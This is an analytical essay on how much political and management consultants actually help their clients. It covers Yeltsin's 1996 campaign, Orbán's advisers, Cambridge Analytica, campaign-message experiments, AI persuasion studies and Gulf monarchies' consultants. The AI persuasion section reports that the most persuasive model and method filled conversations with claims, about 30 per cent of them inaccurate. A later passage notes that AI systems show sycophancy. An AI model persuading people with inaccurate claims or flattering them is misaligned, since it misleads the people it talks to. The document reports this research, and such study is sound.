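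## Consultants to Yeltsin and Orbán: their claims and the record

Few people outside Manafort's circle believed that he had succeeded in Ukraine. Three other American consultants won much wider acceptance for their claims about Russia. In July 1996, days after Boris Yeltsin won a second term as president, George Gorton, Richard Dresner and Joe Shumate told Time magazine that they had secretly guided his campaign. The cover showed Yeltsin holding an American flag, with the caption "Yanks to the Rescue". According to Voice of San Diego (2008), the consultants hired a publicist, and the television channel Showtime later made a film about them, with Jeff Goldblum as Gorton.

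### The Americans in Room 1120

At the start of 1996, Yeltsin's approval rating was about 6 per cent, and the Communists under Gennady Zyuganov had just won the parliamentary election. According to *Rescuing Boris*, a Time story by Kramer (1996), a businessman with friends in the Kremlin recruited the American consultants for $250,000 plus expenses. They worked for four months in a guarded Moscow hotel, across the corridor from Yeltsin's daughter, Tatyana Dyachenko. They said they taught her how to use polls and focus groups, and persuaded the campaign to attack the Communists instead of defending Yeltsin's record.

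Even by their own account, the Americans never met Yeltsin. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Claim Role in Yeltsin Win* adds that they spoke no Russian and sent Dyachenko unsigned memos. In April they recommended that Yeltsin speak for no more than 15 minutes to a lively, mixed crowd, but he spoke for almost an hour to middle-aged men in suits.

The consultants made up some of their advice. They told the campaign to repeat every message between eight and twelve times. They had no data to support that figure, but Shumate recalls that the Russians accepted it without question. In May, when Yeltsin's closest aide suggested postponing the election, Gorton wrote that victory was certain. He later admitted that it wasn't, but he had wanted the vote to go ahead. Yeltsin then predicted that he would win outright in the first round, and Dresner complained that this gave Yeltsin's supporters a reason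 to stay at home.

Michael McFaul, who had interviewed dozens of campaign officials, replied in the Washington Examiner's *Yanks Brag, Press Bites*. He argued that the Americans kept recommending things the Russians had already decided to do:

| American advice | Date of the memo | What the campaign had already done, according to McFaul |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the Communists | Early March | Aides were discussing this strategy in January |
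| Rebuke officials over unpaid wages | March | Yeltsin's side had started two months earlier |
| Woo Alexander Lebed, a retired general who was also running | 5 May | The two sides had struck a deal weeks earlier |
| Hold the run-off quickly | After the first round in June | The managers had settled this days earlier |

Dyachenko told The New York Times that none of the Americans' work was "central, either in terms of planning or strategy".

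These denials also need some caution, because Russian law barred foreigners from working directly in campaigns and the Russian managers wanted credit for their own work. Strickland, in *Overriding Democracy*, considers parts of the rebuttal unreliable for similar reasons. Kramer also quoted two Russians who praised the Americans. Pavel Borodin, a Kremlin official, said the campaign adopted nearly everything they advised. Mikhail Margolev, who handled Yeltsin's account at an advertising agency, said the Americans got his firm's work accepted because Dyachenko trusted them.

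Margolev's version is the most believable. The one person on the campaign who saw Yeltsin every day may have given more weight to arguments Russians were already making because the Americans backed them. But the Americans were competing with many other advisers. Dikun, in *How Yeltsin Pulled it Off*, describes how a group of experts under the presidential aide Georgy Satarov met at a government country house from February to work out Yeltsin's arguments.

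The advice that mattered most that spring probably came from another Russian, Anatoly Chubais, a former deputy prime minister. Yeltsin recalls in his memoir *Midnight Diaries* that in March he had decrees prepared to dissolve parliament, ban the Communist Party and postpone the election. Dyachenko brought in Chubais, who helped talk him out of it. This is only a memoir, but it was written for the man who received the advice, and he had little reason to credit someone else. It also describes Yeltsin abandoning a plan he had nearly decided on, which the American memos never led him to do.

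### Television, money and fear of the Communists

Yeltsin beat Zyuganov by 35 per cent to 32 in the first round and by 54 to 40 in the run-off on 3 July. The Belfer Center's *Assessing Russia's Democratic Presidential Election*, by a Harvard team that had followed the campaign, suggests that Yeltsin's domination of the press may have been the most important reason he won. He received 53 per cent of media coverage and Zyuganov 18 per cent. Monitors gave each candidate a point for every positive story and subtracted one for every negative one. Before the first round Yeltsin scored +492 and Zyuganov −313.

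The government owned two of the three national channels, and the head of the third, NTV, joined Yeltsin's campaign. Many journalists helped willingly because they expected the Communists to end press freedom. Others took money, and one reported price was $1,000 for a television story.

The law limited each campaign to $2.9 million, but private estimates of Yeltsin's spending ran into the hundreds of millions. Dikun reports that $10 million went on a free anti-Communist newspaper and $15 million on winning over the regional press, partly with articles that Moscow journalists wrote under false names. Together, the two projects cost a hundred times the Americans' fee.

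Yeltsin also promised money to almost everyone, and the International Monetary Fund approved a loan of about $10 billion that spring. Daniel Treisman argued soon after the election that this spending rescued him. Phillips (1999), in *Leaving the Past Behind*, objects that Zyuganov promised much the same and that many of Yeltsin's payments had not arrived by the time people voted. He thinks Russians were mainly rejecting communism.

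Richter's later study, *Wage arrears and economic voting in Russia* (2006), supports Phillips on the payments. It found that about half of workers were still owed wages at the time of the election, and that this lost Yeltsin about 4 per cent of the vote in the run-off. The Americans were right that back pay mattered, but the government left much of it unpaid and Yeltsin still won by more than 13 points.

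Fear of the Communists also makes the rating of 6 per cent a misleading starting point. To win a run-off, Yeltsin only had to be less unpopular than Zyuganov. Lebed's endorsement helped, but most of the 18.5 points Yeltsin gained between the rounds came from elsewhere. An exit poll found that 56 per cent of Lebed's first-round voters chose Yeltsin in the run-off, which accounts for about 8 points. McFaul, in *Russia's 1996 Presidential Election*, even argues that observers should have expected Yeltsin to win.

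The victory helped Yeltsin's career more than his cause. *The Road From 1996* (Kolesnikov, 2016) calls it Pyrrhic because the manipulation set a precedent for the Putin era.

### Finkelstein, Birnbaum and George Soros

Arthur Finkelstein was a Republican pollster who worked for Richard Nixon and Ronald Reagan. He believed that most voters decide before a campaign begins, so it is easier to demoralise an opponent's supporters than to convert them. He advised clients to talk about an enemy instead of themselves. Grassegger (2019), in *The Unbelievable Story Of The Plot Against George Soros*, interviewed Finkelstein's partner, George Birnbaum. By this account, the Israeli politician Benjamin Netanyahu introduced the pair to Viktor Orbán in 2008, and two years later Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. "We blew the Socialist party off the table even before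 the election," Birnbaum said.

The Socialists had mostly caused their own decline. In September 2006 Hungarian radio broadcast a recording of the Socialist prime minister, Ferenc Gyurcsány, telling colleagues that they had lied to the public morning, noon and night. Riots followed, and Fidesz won that autumn's local elections and held a large lead in the polls from then on. In a March 2008 referendum, more than 80 per cent of voters sided with Fidesz against fees for health care and university tuition. By then Fidesz had roughly twice the Socialists' support among decided voters. The financial crisis that autumn weakened the government further.

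Fidesz would almost certainly have won in 2010 without the consultants, but they have a better claim to credit for the size of the victory. Fidesz won 263 of 386 seats, only five more than it needed for the two-thirds majority that let Orbán rewrite the constitution. A good campaign could easily have added six seats, but so could many other factors.

Orbán then lacked a strong opponent. Birnbaum says Finkelstein proposed George Soros for the role. Soros was a Hungarian-born American financier who funded liberal causes and had once paid for Orbán to study at Oxford. Government-aligned media began attacking him in August 2013, and the campaign grew after the refugee crisis of 2015. In 2017 the government put up posters of his face across the country, and Political Research Associates' *Enemy in the Making* (2020) puts the cost to taxpayers that year at more than €40 million.

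The Intercept (2019) disputes that Finkelstein invented this enemy, since Fox News had portrayed Soros as a secret "puppet master" in a 2010 series. But it accepts that the two consultants brought the idea to Hungary, and advice can be useful without being original. The more serious problem is that the detailed account of their role comes from Birnbaum. Finkelstein died in 2017, Orbán has barely mentioned him in public, and Birnbaum would not say whether they wrote the slogans or only suggested the concept.

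Grassegger writes that the campaign worked, and points to Orbán's victories in 2014 and 2018. Fidesz's results give a less clear picture:

| Election | Fidesz list vote | Seats | Finkelstein's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 42.0% | 164 of 386 | Not yet hired |
| 2010 | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | Adviser |
| 2014 | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | Adviser |
| 2018 | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | Died eight months earlier |
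| 2022 | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | None |
| 2026 | 36.3% (domestic vote) | 52 of 199 | None |

Fidesz's vote share fell by almost eight percentage points in 2014, the first election after the attacks on Soros began. It kept a two-thirds majority because it had changed the electoral rules and faced a divided opposition. Its best result came in 2022, more than four years after Finkelstein's death and a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

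Hamrak, Jenne and colleagues tested the Soros message in a survey experiment (*The public opinion effects of antisemitic elite cues*, 2025). They told a randomly chosen part of their sample that Soros had endorsed a policy. Support for the policy fell among government voters but rose among the government's opponents. People used his name to decide which side to take, which fits Birnbaum's stated aim of keeping the base energised. The experiment doesn't show that the posters won over anyone who wasn't already on Orbán's side.

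### How Orbán lost in 2026

After sixteen years in power, Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar, who had broken with Fidesz two years earlier. Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, reports that Magyar's party, TISZA, won 55.8 per cent of the domestic list vote and 141 seats. TISZA won 96 of the 106 single-member districts, helped by the electoral rules that had previously helped Fidesz.

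Orbán still had friendly media, public money and Finkelstein's template. The Loop's *From Soros to Zelenskyy* points out that the new billboards copied the Soros posters, with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, as the smiling enemy. Fidesz added AI-made campaign material, which D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* calls a flop. Magyar turned some of it into jokes.

Orbán may also have had help from Moscow. In March, Panyi reported in *Putin's GRU-linked Election Fixers Are Already in Budapest to Help Orbán* (2026) that a three-person team working for Russian military intelligence had arrived in Budapest weeks earlier. According to Panyi, Sergei Kiriyenko, who manages elections for Putin, was overseeing the operation. Panyi's sources were anonymous security officials from several countries, and it was unclear whether the team had begun its work.

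The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary Votes. Moscow Decides?* summarises press reports of two more Russian plans. The Social Design Agency, the Kremlin contractor behind many fake news stories, proposed to fill Hungarian social media with pro-Orbán posts that looked local. Russian intelligence officers suggested staging an attack on Orbán to shift the campaign from the economy to security. Whatever the Russians did was not enough to make up a 19-point gap, but nobody has shown how much of these plans they carried out, so the election result is weak evidence about the quality of their advice.

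Demeny and Krekó (2026), in *Orbán's Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, argue that the media system misled the people who ran it. For years it had portrayed Orbán as uniquely competent and certain to win, and much of the governing camp came to believe this. The leadership then failed to see why TISZA appealed to people and kept repeating that a vote for Magyar was a vote for war. That argument lost force as the share of Hungarians who saw a danger of war fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent a year later. Magyar had also warned his supporters to expect smears, so the attacks did not surprise them.

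This would be sycophancy on a national scale, in which a ruler hears his own flattery repeated by the media he controls. It is plausible, but some evidence is against it. Independent polls had shown TISZA ahead since the previous summer, and one anonymous source told The Washington Post, "I've never seen Fidesz so nervous." Orbán's people may have known they were losing and repeated the war message because they had nothing better. The economy was stagnant, and hospitals and trains were weak campaign issues for them.

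The defeat had many other causes. The Carnegie Endowment's *How Fidesz Lost* (2026) begins with a 2024 scandal over a presidential pardon for a man who had helped cover up child abuse, which damaged a party that claimed to defend families. Other opposition parties stood aside to avoid splitting the vote, unlike in 2014. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and TISZA built some 2,500 local groups. Turnout reached 79 per cent. As a former insider, Magyar could also tell Fidesz voters that the party had betrayed them, without asking them to apologise for supporting it.

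Magyar's methods are already gaining a reputation too. D-Hub, which publishes an "Anti-Authoritarian Toolkit", finds that his victory demonstrated several of the toolkit's techniques.

### Cambridge Analytica and Team Jorge

Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, claimed to have some 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults and to be able to use them to fit political messages to people's personalities. In 2018 journalists revealed that it had obtained data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. Channel 4 News also secretly filmed its chief executive, Alexander Nix, taking credit for most of Trump's campaign.

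The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, seized the firm's computers and reported her conclusions to Parliament in October 2020. She found that the firm mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology, and that the figure of 5,000 may have been exaggerated. Its personality predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained the models, and some of its own staff doubted them. She also found no significant involvement in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Denham investigated the firm's use of data and did not measure its effect on votes, but her findings leave little reason to believe that it had unusually powerful methods.

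Team Jorge, a group of Israeli contractors, claimed an even better record. Its leader, Tal Hanan, told undercover reporters that the group had worked on 33 presidential-level campaigns and succeeded in 27. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, published the claim in 2023. Hanan denied wrongdoing.

If all 33 races had been even, Hanan's clients would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of winning 27 or more of them (82 per cent) by luck. But if his clients were mostly presidents with an 80 per cent chance of re-election, they would have won about 26 without him.

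Checking the claim would require a list of all 33 campaigns, with contracts or payments to prove that the group worked on them, what each client asked for, and the polling when the work began. Hanan provided none of this. Reporters did confirm that he had broken into private accounts, and they traced some of his fake social media profiles. In one demonstration he entered the accounts of advisers to William Ruto, who was then running for president of Kenya and went on to win.

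### Why the claims survive

Consultants are hired for their record, so they have good reason to exaggerate it. Manafort needed new clients, and even Kermit Roosevelt, who was no longer planning coups, had a memoir to promote. Clients seldom correct the exaggerations, since most would rather not discuss whom they hired.

Losers often help spread consultants' claims, because it is less painful to have lost to a secret technique than to a more popular opponent. Many people who were shocked by the votes of 2016 found Cambridge Analytica a convenient explanation. Journalists and film producers also like such stories, which are more interesting than one about an incumbent who controls television and wins an election.

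Chance can also give a consultant an impressive record. Suppose 64 consultants have no skill, and each works on five races that could go either way. About half will win their first race, half of those will also win their second, and so on, leaving about two who win all five. The chance that at least one has a perfect record is 87 per cent, and journalists will probably interview that consultant rather than the others. If the consultants instead choose clients who each have an 80 per cent chance of winning, about 21 of them will have perfect records.

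Skill would be hard to see among these results. Suppose ten of the 64 are good enough to raise a client's chances from 50 to 60 per cent. On average, 0.8 of those ten would win all five races, as would 1.7 of the other 54. A client who hired someone with five straight wins would therefore have only about one chance in three of getting a skilled consultant. Experiments that measure the effect of campaign messages directly are a much better guide.

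Clients could improve their odds by asking about defeats, but people rarely remember those. Finkelstein became famous when Netanyahu came from 20 points behind to win the Israeli election of 1996 by less than one point. Suicide bombings that killed about 60 people that winter and spring did much to close the gap. On election night, when early projections showed a narrow defeat, Finkelstein told Netanyahu not to worry: "I always win the close ones." Three years later Netanyahu ran again with Finkelstein's help and lost by 12 points.

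## What experiments show about the value of campaign advice

Nobody knows how Netanyahu would have done without Finkelstein's advice, so nobody can say what it was worth to him. An experiment avoids this problem by showing a message to randomly chosen voters and comparing them with voters who did not see it. The only large body of such evidence comes from American campaigns. Most of it concerns messages, which are a small part of strategic advice but the easiest part to test.

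### Do candidates with consultants win more votes?

In an early study from 1997, Stephen Medvic and Silvo Lenart found that congressional candidates who hired consultants won higher shares of the vote than those who did not, according to *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns* (Martin and Peskowitz, 2017). But the study was not an experiment, and the consultants may not have caused the difference, because strong candidates can raise more money and attract better consultants.

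Candidates who hire consultants can average more votes than those who don't, even if consultants make no difference. Suppose that, with or without a consultant, a hundred strong challengers average 45 per cent of the vote and a hundred weak ones average 35. If 80 of the strong challengers and 20 of the weak ones hire a consultant, the candidates with consultants will average 43 per cent and those without will average 37. Researchers can control for money and experience, but a consultant choosing between two clients may know things about them that aren't in the data.

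There is better evidence that specialists do some campaign work well. Martin and Peskowitz cite a study by Mann and Klofstad, who found that phone calls from firms specialising in politics got more people to vote than calls from ordinary call centres. But this is skill in carrying out a plan, which a campaign can buy without taking anyone's advice.

Candidates also have reason to be cautious because of how consultants are paid. Television time accounted for just over a quarter of spending in congressional campaigns from 2010 to 2014, or 47 per cent including the cost of the firms that made and placed the advertisements. In a survey of consultants by the political scientist Matt Grossmann, about 54 per cent often charged a percentage of what the client spent. A consultant paid this way earns more by recommending more advertising, even if spending the money on door-to-door canvassing would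 win more votes.

Only 6 per cent of the consultants often made their fee depend on victory, although 35 per cent often received a bonus for it. Such a bonus rewards winning rather than doing better than expected. A consultant can earn one for winning a safe seat, but not for raising a hopeless challenger's vote from 30 per cent to 45.

Martin and Peskowitz also found that firms charged higher markups in uncompetitive races and to first-time candidates. Candidates seem to learn to bargain with their consultants, but not necessarily to judge the advice.

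### Can professionals tell which messages persuade?

If consultants know anything that other people don't, it should be which arguments will change voters' minds. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they know this.

Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes an experiment that tested 172 short messages on 21 issues, such as cancelling student debt and increasing border security. The researchers took the messages from real sources, including voter guides and politicians' social media accounts. One message for legalising marijuana cited a poll in which 66 per cent of Americans supported it. The 23,167 participants either read messages on three of the issues or read none, and gave their opinions. The difference in opinions between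 the two groups showed how much each message had persuaded people.

Next, 1,524 people who worked in politics and 21,247 members of the public predicted the results. Both groups did barely better than chance. The public expected messages to have much larger effects than they did. Once the researchers allowed for that, the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully better than the public's. Experienced practitioners and those who considered themselves experts on an issue did no better.

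Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that 65 per cent of the practitioners had worked in politics for more than a decade, and 91 per cent had helped to develop messages. They also disagreed with one another, according to Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, which summarises an interview with Broockman, so the profession had no shared theory, not even a mistaken one.

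The study has some limits. On average, fewer than 400 people read each message, so the measured effects were noisy and even a perfect forecaster would have seemed to make mistakes. That noise could hide a small amount of skill, but a large amount should still have shown up. Most of the practitioners (72 per cent) were Democrats, and they predicted effects on the general public, although much of their work targets narrower groups.

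Experts sometimes forecast better than this. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than the public did, although all groups overestimated the effects. Public health messages may be easier to judge than political ones, but seven messages are too few to support a firm conclusion.

### How much a message can change

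A persuasion effect is the change in vote or opinion that a message causes, measured by comparing people who received it with people who did not. If 48 per cent of people who saw an advertisement support a candidate, compared with 47 per cent of those who did not see it, the effect is one percentage point.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Real campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters by post, by telephone or in person, and researchers later asked contacted and uncontacted voters about their choice. Their best estimate of the average effect on vote choice in a general election was zero. Their best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, though they had less evidence for it.

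The common explanation for small effects, that the two sides cancel each other out, can't account for this result. To cancel the effect, an opponent would have had to reply only to the voters in the experiment whom the campaign had contacted, without knowing who they were.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that most Americans can choose by party and have already heard the arguments they care about by election day. The results fit this explanation fairly well. Campaign contact did persuade people in primaries and referendums, where voters have no party label on the ballot to follow. It also persuaded people many months before a general election, but those effects faded before anyone voted.

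In one exception, campaigns had some success when they faced an opponent with unusually unpopular positions and spent heavily on finding voters who might care. One organisation ran large experiments early in the campaign to find these voters, then concentrated on them.

Presidential advertisements had similarly small effects in experiments. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested advertisements during the 2016 campaign. According to the summary in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), the average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.049 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

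### What testing is worth in a close race

An average can hide large differences between advertisements. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) measured these differences in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, using records from Swayable, a company that tests advertisements for campaigns. The records covered all 146 of its relevant experiments from the 2018 and 2020 elections, with 617 advertisements for Democratic candidates and more than 500,000 viewers. Four of the researchers had a financial interest in Swayable, but the agreement with the company allowed the team to publish whatever it found, and because the study used every relevant experiment, nobody could leave out the failures.

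In each experiment, some people watched a campaign advertisement and others watched a public service film on a subject such as texting while driving. The average advertisement raised support by 2.3 points in 2018, by 1.2 points in the 2020 races below the presidency, and by 0.8 points in the presidential race. The experiments measured support minutes after viewing, so the effects on election day should be smaller.

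The standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average. If the effects follow a bell curve, roughly a sixth of advertisements are at least 1.5 times as effective as the average, and another sixth are less than half as effective. The usual theories were little help in predicting which advertisements would work best. Advertisements about issues did well in 2018 but not in 2020. Female speakers helped in the 2020 presidential race but not in the others. Almost none of the features the team coded, including tone, emotion and the use of facts, consistently made advertisements more effective.

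This helps explain why the professionals in the other study predicted so badly. Consultants learn from experience what worked in past campaigns, which is a poor guide to what will work in the next one.

To estimate the value of testing, Hewitt and colleagues assumed that ordinary television advertising gains one net vote for every $200, a figure from earlier research. A new advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and each test viewer costs $2.50. In their simulation, a campaign with $1 million for advertising should spend roughly a tenth of it on making and testing several versions. It then gains 1,581 more votes than if it spent everything on an untested advertisement. A campaign with $5 million gains 15,197 more votes by testing.

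Suppose a million people vote and each side has $1 million. Without testing, each side's advertising gains 5,000 votes, and the gains cancel out. If only one side tests, it gets a lead of 1,581 votes, or 0.16 percentage points, which changes the winner only if the other side would otherwise have won by less than that. If both sides test, neither gets a lead, and both have spent part of their budgets on the tests. Neither can then stop testing without giving the other the lead.

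The result is different if one side has $5 million and the other $1 million. The simulation contains only one campaign, so the table simply subtracts one side's votes from the other's:

| Who tests | Votes gained by the richer side | Votes gained by the poorer side | Richer side's lead from advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Only the poorer side | 25,000 | 6,581 | 18,419 |
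| Only the richer side | 40,197 | 5,000 | 35,197 |
| Both | 40,197 | 6,581 | 33,616 |

When both sides test their advertisements, the richer side's lead grows by more than 13,000 votes. The poorer side gains almost nothing from testing because it can't afford to show its better advertisement to many people. Equal access to good advice would therefore widen the richer side's lead in this race.

These numbers are probably too high. The cost of a vote must rise as a campaign keeps showing advertisements to the same million people. The simulation also assumes that the best advertisement in a survey is still the best on election day, which nobody has properly tested. If Kalla and Broockman are right that the average effect in a general election is close to zero, an advertisement 50% more effective than average still has very little effect.

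Actual campaigns also used smaller tests than the simulation recommends. In the 2020 races below the presidency, about 350 people watched each advertisement, too few to reliably detect a half-point difference, so many of the campaigns were probably still choosing partly by luck. By comparison, $115,000 would pay for five new advertisements and 16,000 viewers.

Broockman believes that testing can "easily double" the effectiveness of advertising money, according to Lempinen (2024) in *Deep data—and big money—are driving a new era in political advertising*. His own team's simulation gives smaller gains of 32 per cent for a campaign with $1 million and 61 per cent for one with $5 million. These are still much larger than the forecasting study gives reason to expect from a consultant's instinct. Only 53 per cent of surveyed practitioners said they often used rigorous tests, according to *How Well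 Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* by Grow Progress, a company with an interest in message testing.

### The choices that nobody tests

A consultant could reasonably reply that choosing between two versions of a paragraph was never the valuable part of the job. Grossmann asks whether strategists know things that scholars don't measure, such as which issue to fight on or whether to run at all. Kalla and Broockman accept that their evidence doesn't cover a candidate's qualities, positions or overall message. In their one exception for general elections, campaigns could persuade people when the opponent had taken unpopular positions, which suggests that positions matter.

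The history of other countries gives this reply some support. In Russia in 1999, the Kremlin's most effective move was to put a new party on the ballot, which nobody would have discovered by testing slogans. The American experiments also come almost entirely from contests between two familiar parties, and voters who have never heard of half the parties on the ballot may be easier to persuade. A government that controls television can do more than add another advertisement to those people already see. The independent channel NTV had an effect on the Russian vote several times larger than that of an average American advertisement.

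So strategists may well have skill that the experiments miss. But it is hard to see how they would have acquired it, or how they would know they had it. People become good at forecasting when they get quick, clear feedback, and a strategist gets one result per race, with dozens of possible causes. Suppose a strategist works on six evenly matched races every two years for twenty years, and her judgement raises each client's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. She can expect to win 36 of the 60 races instead of 30. A strategist with no skill would win at least 36 about one time in thirteen, so even after twenty years she could not be sure that she had any skill.

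The forecasting study shows that an adviser with confidence, long experience and a high fee can still know very little. This should make a candidate less willing to accept advice on larger questions without evidence, though the study doesn't prove that such advice is equally poor.

### Persuasion by AI

Since 2025, experiments in which an AI system talks to people have produced much larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a statement before and after. A conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a written message from the same model did.

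The best method was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which Cambridge Analytica had claimed as its speciality, added less than half a percentage point on average. The most persuasive combination of model and method would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, but about 30 per cent of its factual claims were inaccurate.

A later set of experiments compared AI with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They still lost:

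| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers from a public tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage came mainly from speed. It wrote nearly 300 words in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI did no better than the coached debaters when it had to write at a human pace and length.

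These figures are about ten times the one-point effects of campaign advertisements, but the two are not directly comparable. The AI experiments measured opinions on policies, where people have no party label to follow, rather than votes for candidates. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that very few studies have tested AI directly against real campaign advertisements. The participants were also taking part in a survey, and their conversations lasted about 14 minutes, which is longer than most undecided voters will give a campaign without being paid.

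Much of the effect also faded. When the researchers went back to participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. An effect of 1.9 points could still decide an election if it carried over to votes, but a campaign would have to reach people shortly before the election or repeatedly.

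In all these experiments, AI did the work of a canvasser, defending an assigned position to an assigned person. Even a campaign with a million such canvassers would still need a strategist to decide what they should argue for, and the experiments don't show whether AI would do that well.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations with measured changes in opinion. The model then predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Using its choices made freely available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but the leading commercial models gained only 0.6 on average. Political professionals had barely beaten chance at a similar task. They had experience but not the thousands of measured results the model learned from, so it seems that any person or machine could learn the skill with that kind of feedback.

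Coaching the debaters was less promising. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and could check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they still wrote their own messages, which were longer and made about 50% more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could easily have been chance.

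## Management consultants in the Gulf monarchies and South Africa

Management consultants sell governments plans for running a ministry or a whole economy. They get even less feedback than campaign consultants, who at least find out who won. A school reform, for example, takes years, and its planners have often left before anyone can judge it. The best-known firms, McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and Bain, are American.

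Calvert Jones's *Adviser to the King* (2019) is the closest study of expert advisers at the courts of autocrats. She spent nineteen months in the Gulf monarchies between 2009 and 2017, interviewed more than sixty-five advisers, and watched some of them with rulers at palace events. Most of the advisers worked on education, and they came from universities and think tanks as well as consulting firms. Her *All the King's Consultants* puts the Gulf consulting market at more than $2.8 billion in 2017, almost half of it in Saudi Arabia, where some people call the planning ministry the "Ministry of McKinsey".

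### From candour to silence

Jones found that newly arrived advisers often told rulers things they didn't know. In education, they gathered data that nobody had collected before, and drew attention to poorly qualified teachers and overstaffed ministries. One adviser said rulers often knew less about their own schools than he did, because he had talked to teachers and parents. Early reports could be blunt. Tony Blair's consultancy wrote a "scathing" one for the emir of Kuwait, and McKinsey wrote an embarrassing one about schools in Bahrain, but the public soon forgot both.

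Experts who stayed longer learned to say less, because rulers could dismiss them without explanation and foreigners could lose their visas as well as their jobs. Experts also took the blame for failures. The RAND Corporation spent about ten years advising Qatar's ruling family on schools. One of its experts told Jones that the emir had chosen among the options RAND presented, but when the results disappointed people, they called the changes the "RAND reform".

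Competition made advisers even less willing to object. In Bahrain, the prime minister, the crown prince and the education minister each had their own experts working on school reform. An adviser who objected too much knew that someone else would take the contract. Few advisers told outright lies, although one consultant in Abu Dhabi admitted inventing some performance indicators. More often they mentioned a problem once, in a cheerful presentation, and didn't argue when the ruler ignored it. This is a mild form of sycophancy, a behaviour that researchers also find in AI systems.

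Rulers then became overconfident. An adviser in the United Arab Emirates planned to reform all the schools in seven years. While he was on holiday, the education minister cut this to five, and the day after he returned, the ruler of Dubai cut it to three. The adviser went along with it. When another expert warned officials that no country had reformed its schools without a long investment of time, they replied enthusiastically that they would be the first.

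A consultant in Saudi Arabia said officials would ask him how to reduce energy use without raising prices, and he would tell them it couldn't be done. They would keep asking, sometimes for an hour. He said most consultants eventually offered to look into it, built some mathematical models and charged for a few thousand hours of work.

When a reform failed, rulers usually blamed the consultants and hired another team, or a new official who knew little about the last attempt took over. PricewaterhouseCoopers replaced McKinsey as adviser on Bahrain's schools and made some of the same recommendations. A planner in Kuwait said each new team received a copy of the previous team's instructions.

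This account comes mostly from the advisers and presents them more favorably than their clients. Jones also had no similar reforms carried out without experts to compare against. The ruler who cut a deadline from seven years to three was overconfident before his adviser gave in, and he may have set an impossible deadline just to frighten his officials into working faster. Jones says only that experts enable overconfidence. She has good evidence that they often failed to restrain it, though restraining it was one of the main reasons for hiring them.

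### Three experiments in Kuwait

Rulers also told Jones that famous foreign experts would make reforms more popular. She tested this claim by having Kuwaiti students read invented news stories about a government plan.

In the first experiment, 281 women read about a reform of either education or infrastructure. About half also read that international experts were helping, with a description of their credentials. The table converts most answers to a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

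| | No experts | With experts | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the reform | 67 | 63 | 0.29 |
| Support after reading that a similar project abroad had failed | 72 | 64 | 0.40 |
| Confidence that the reform would succeed | 59 | 59 | none |
| Patriotism | 99 | 96 | 0.29 |
| Optimism about technological progress | 57 | 66 | 0.42 |
| Nobel Prize winners expected from Kuwait in ten years | 6.4 | 9.8 | 0.29 |

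Jones estimates that support fell by 5 points after controlling for the type of reform. Support seems to rise after the bad news only because the first measure also includes each student's guess about what other Kuwaitis would think. Experts made the students more optimistic about progress in general but less willing to back the actual plan.

In the second experiment, 200 women got the same story about a traffic plan, but the nationality of the experts varied. Support was 71 when the experts were Kuwaiti or Chinese and 63 when they were American. Simple dislike of foreigners can't explain this difference. Jones suspects that Kuwaitis had seen too many Western teams come and go, though she didn't test that directly.

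In the third, 167 men read about a reform by experts who had either "arrived yesterday" or lived in Kuwait for ten years. Support was 49 for the newcomers' reform and 71 for the long-term residents' reform, a very large difference of 1.23 standard deviations. But the phrase "arrived yesterday" is likely to create distrust, and no group read about a reform without experts, so the result doesn't show that long-serving experts add any support.

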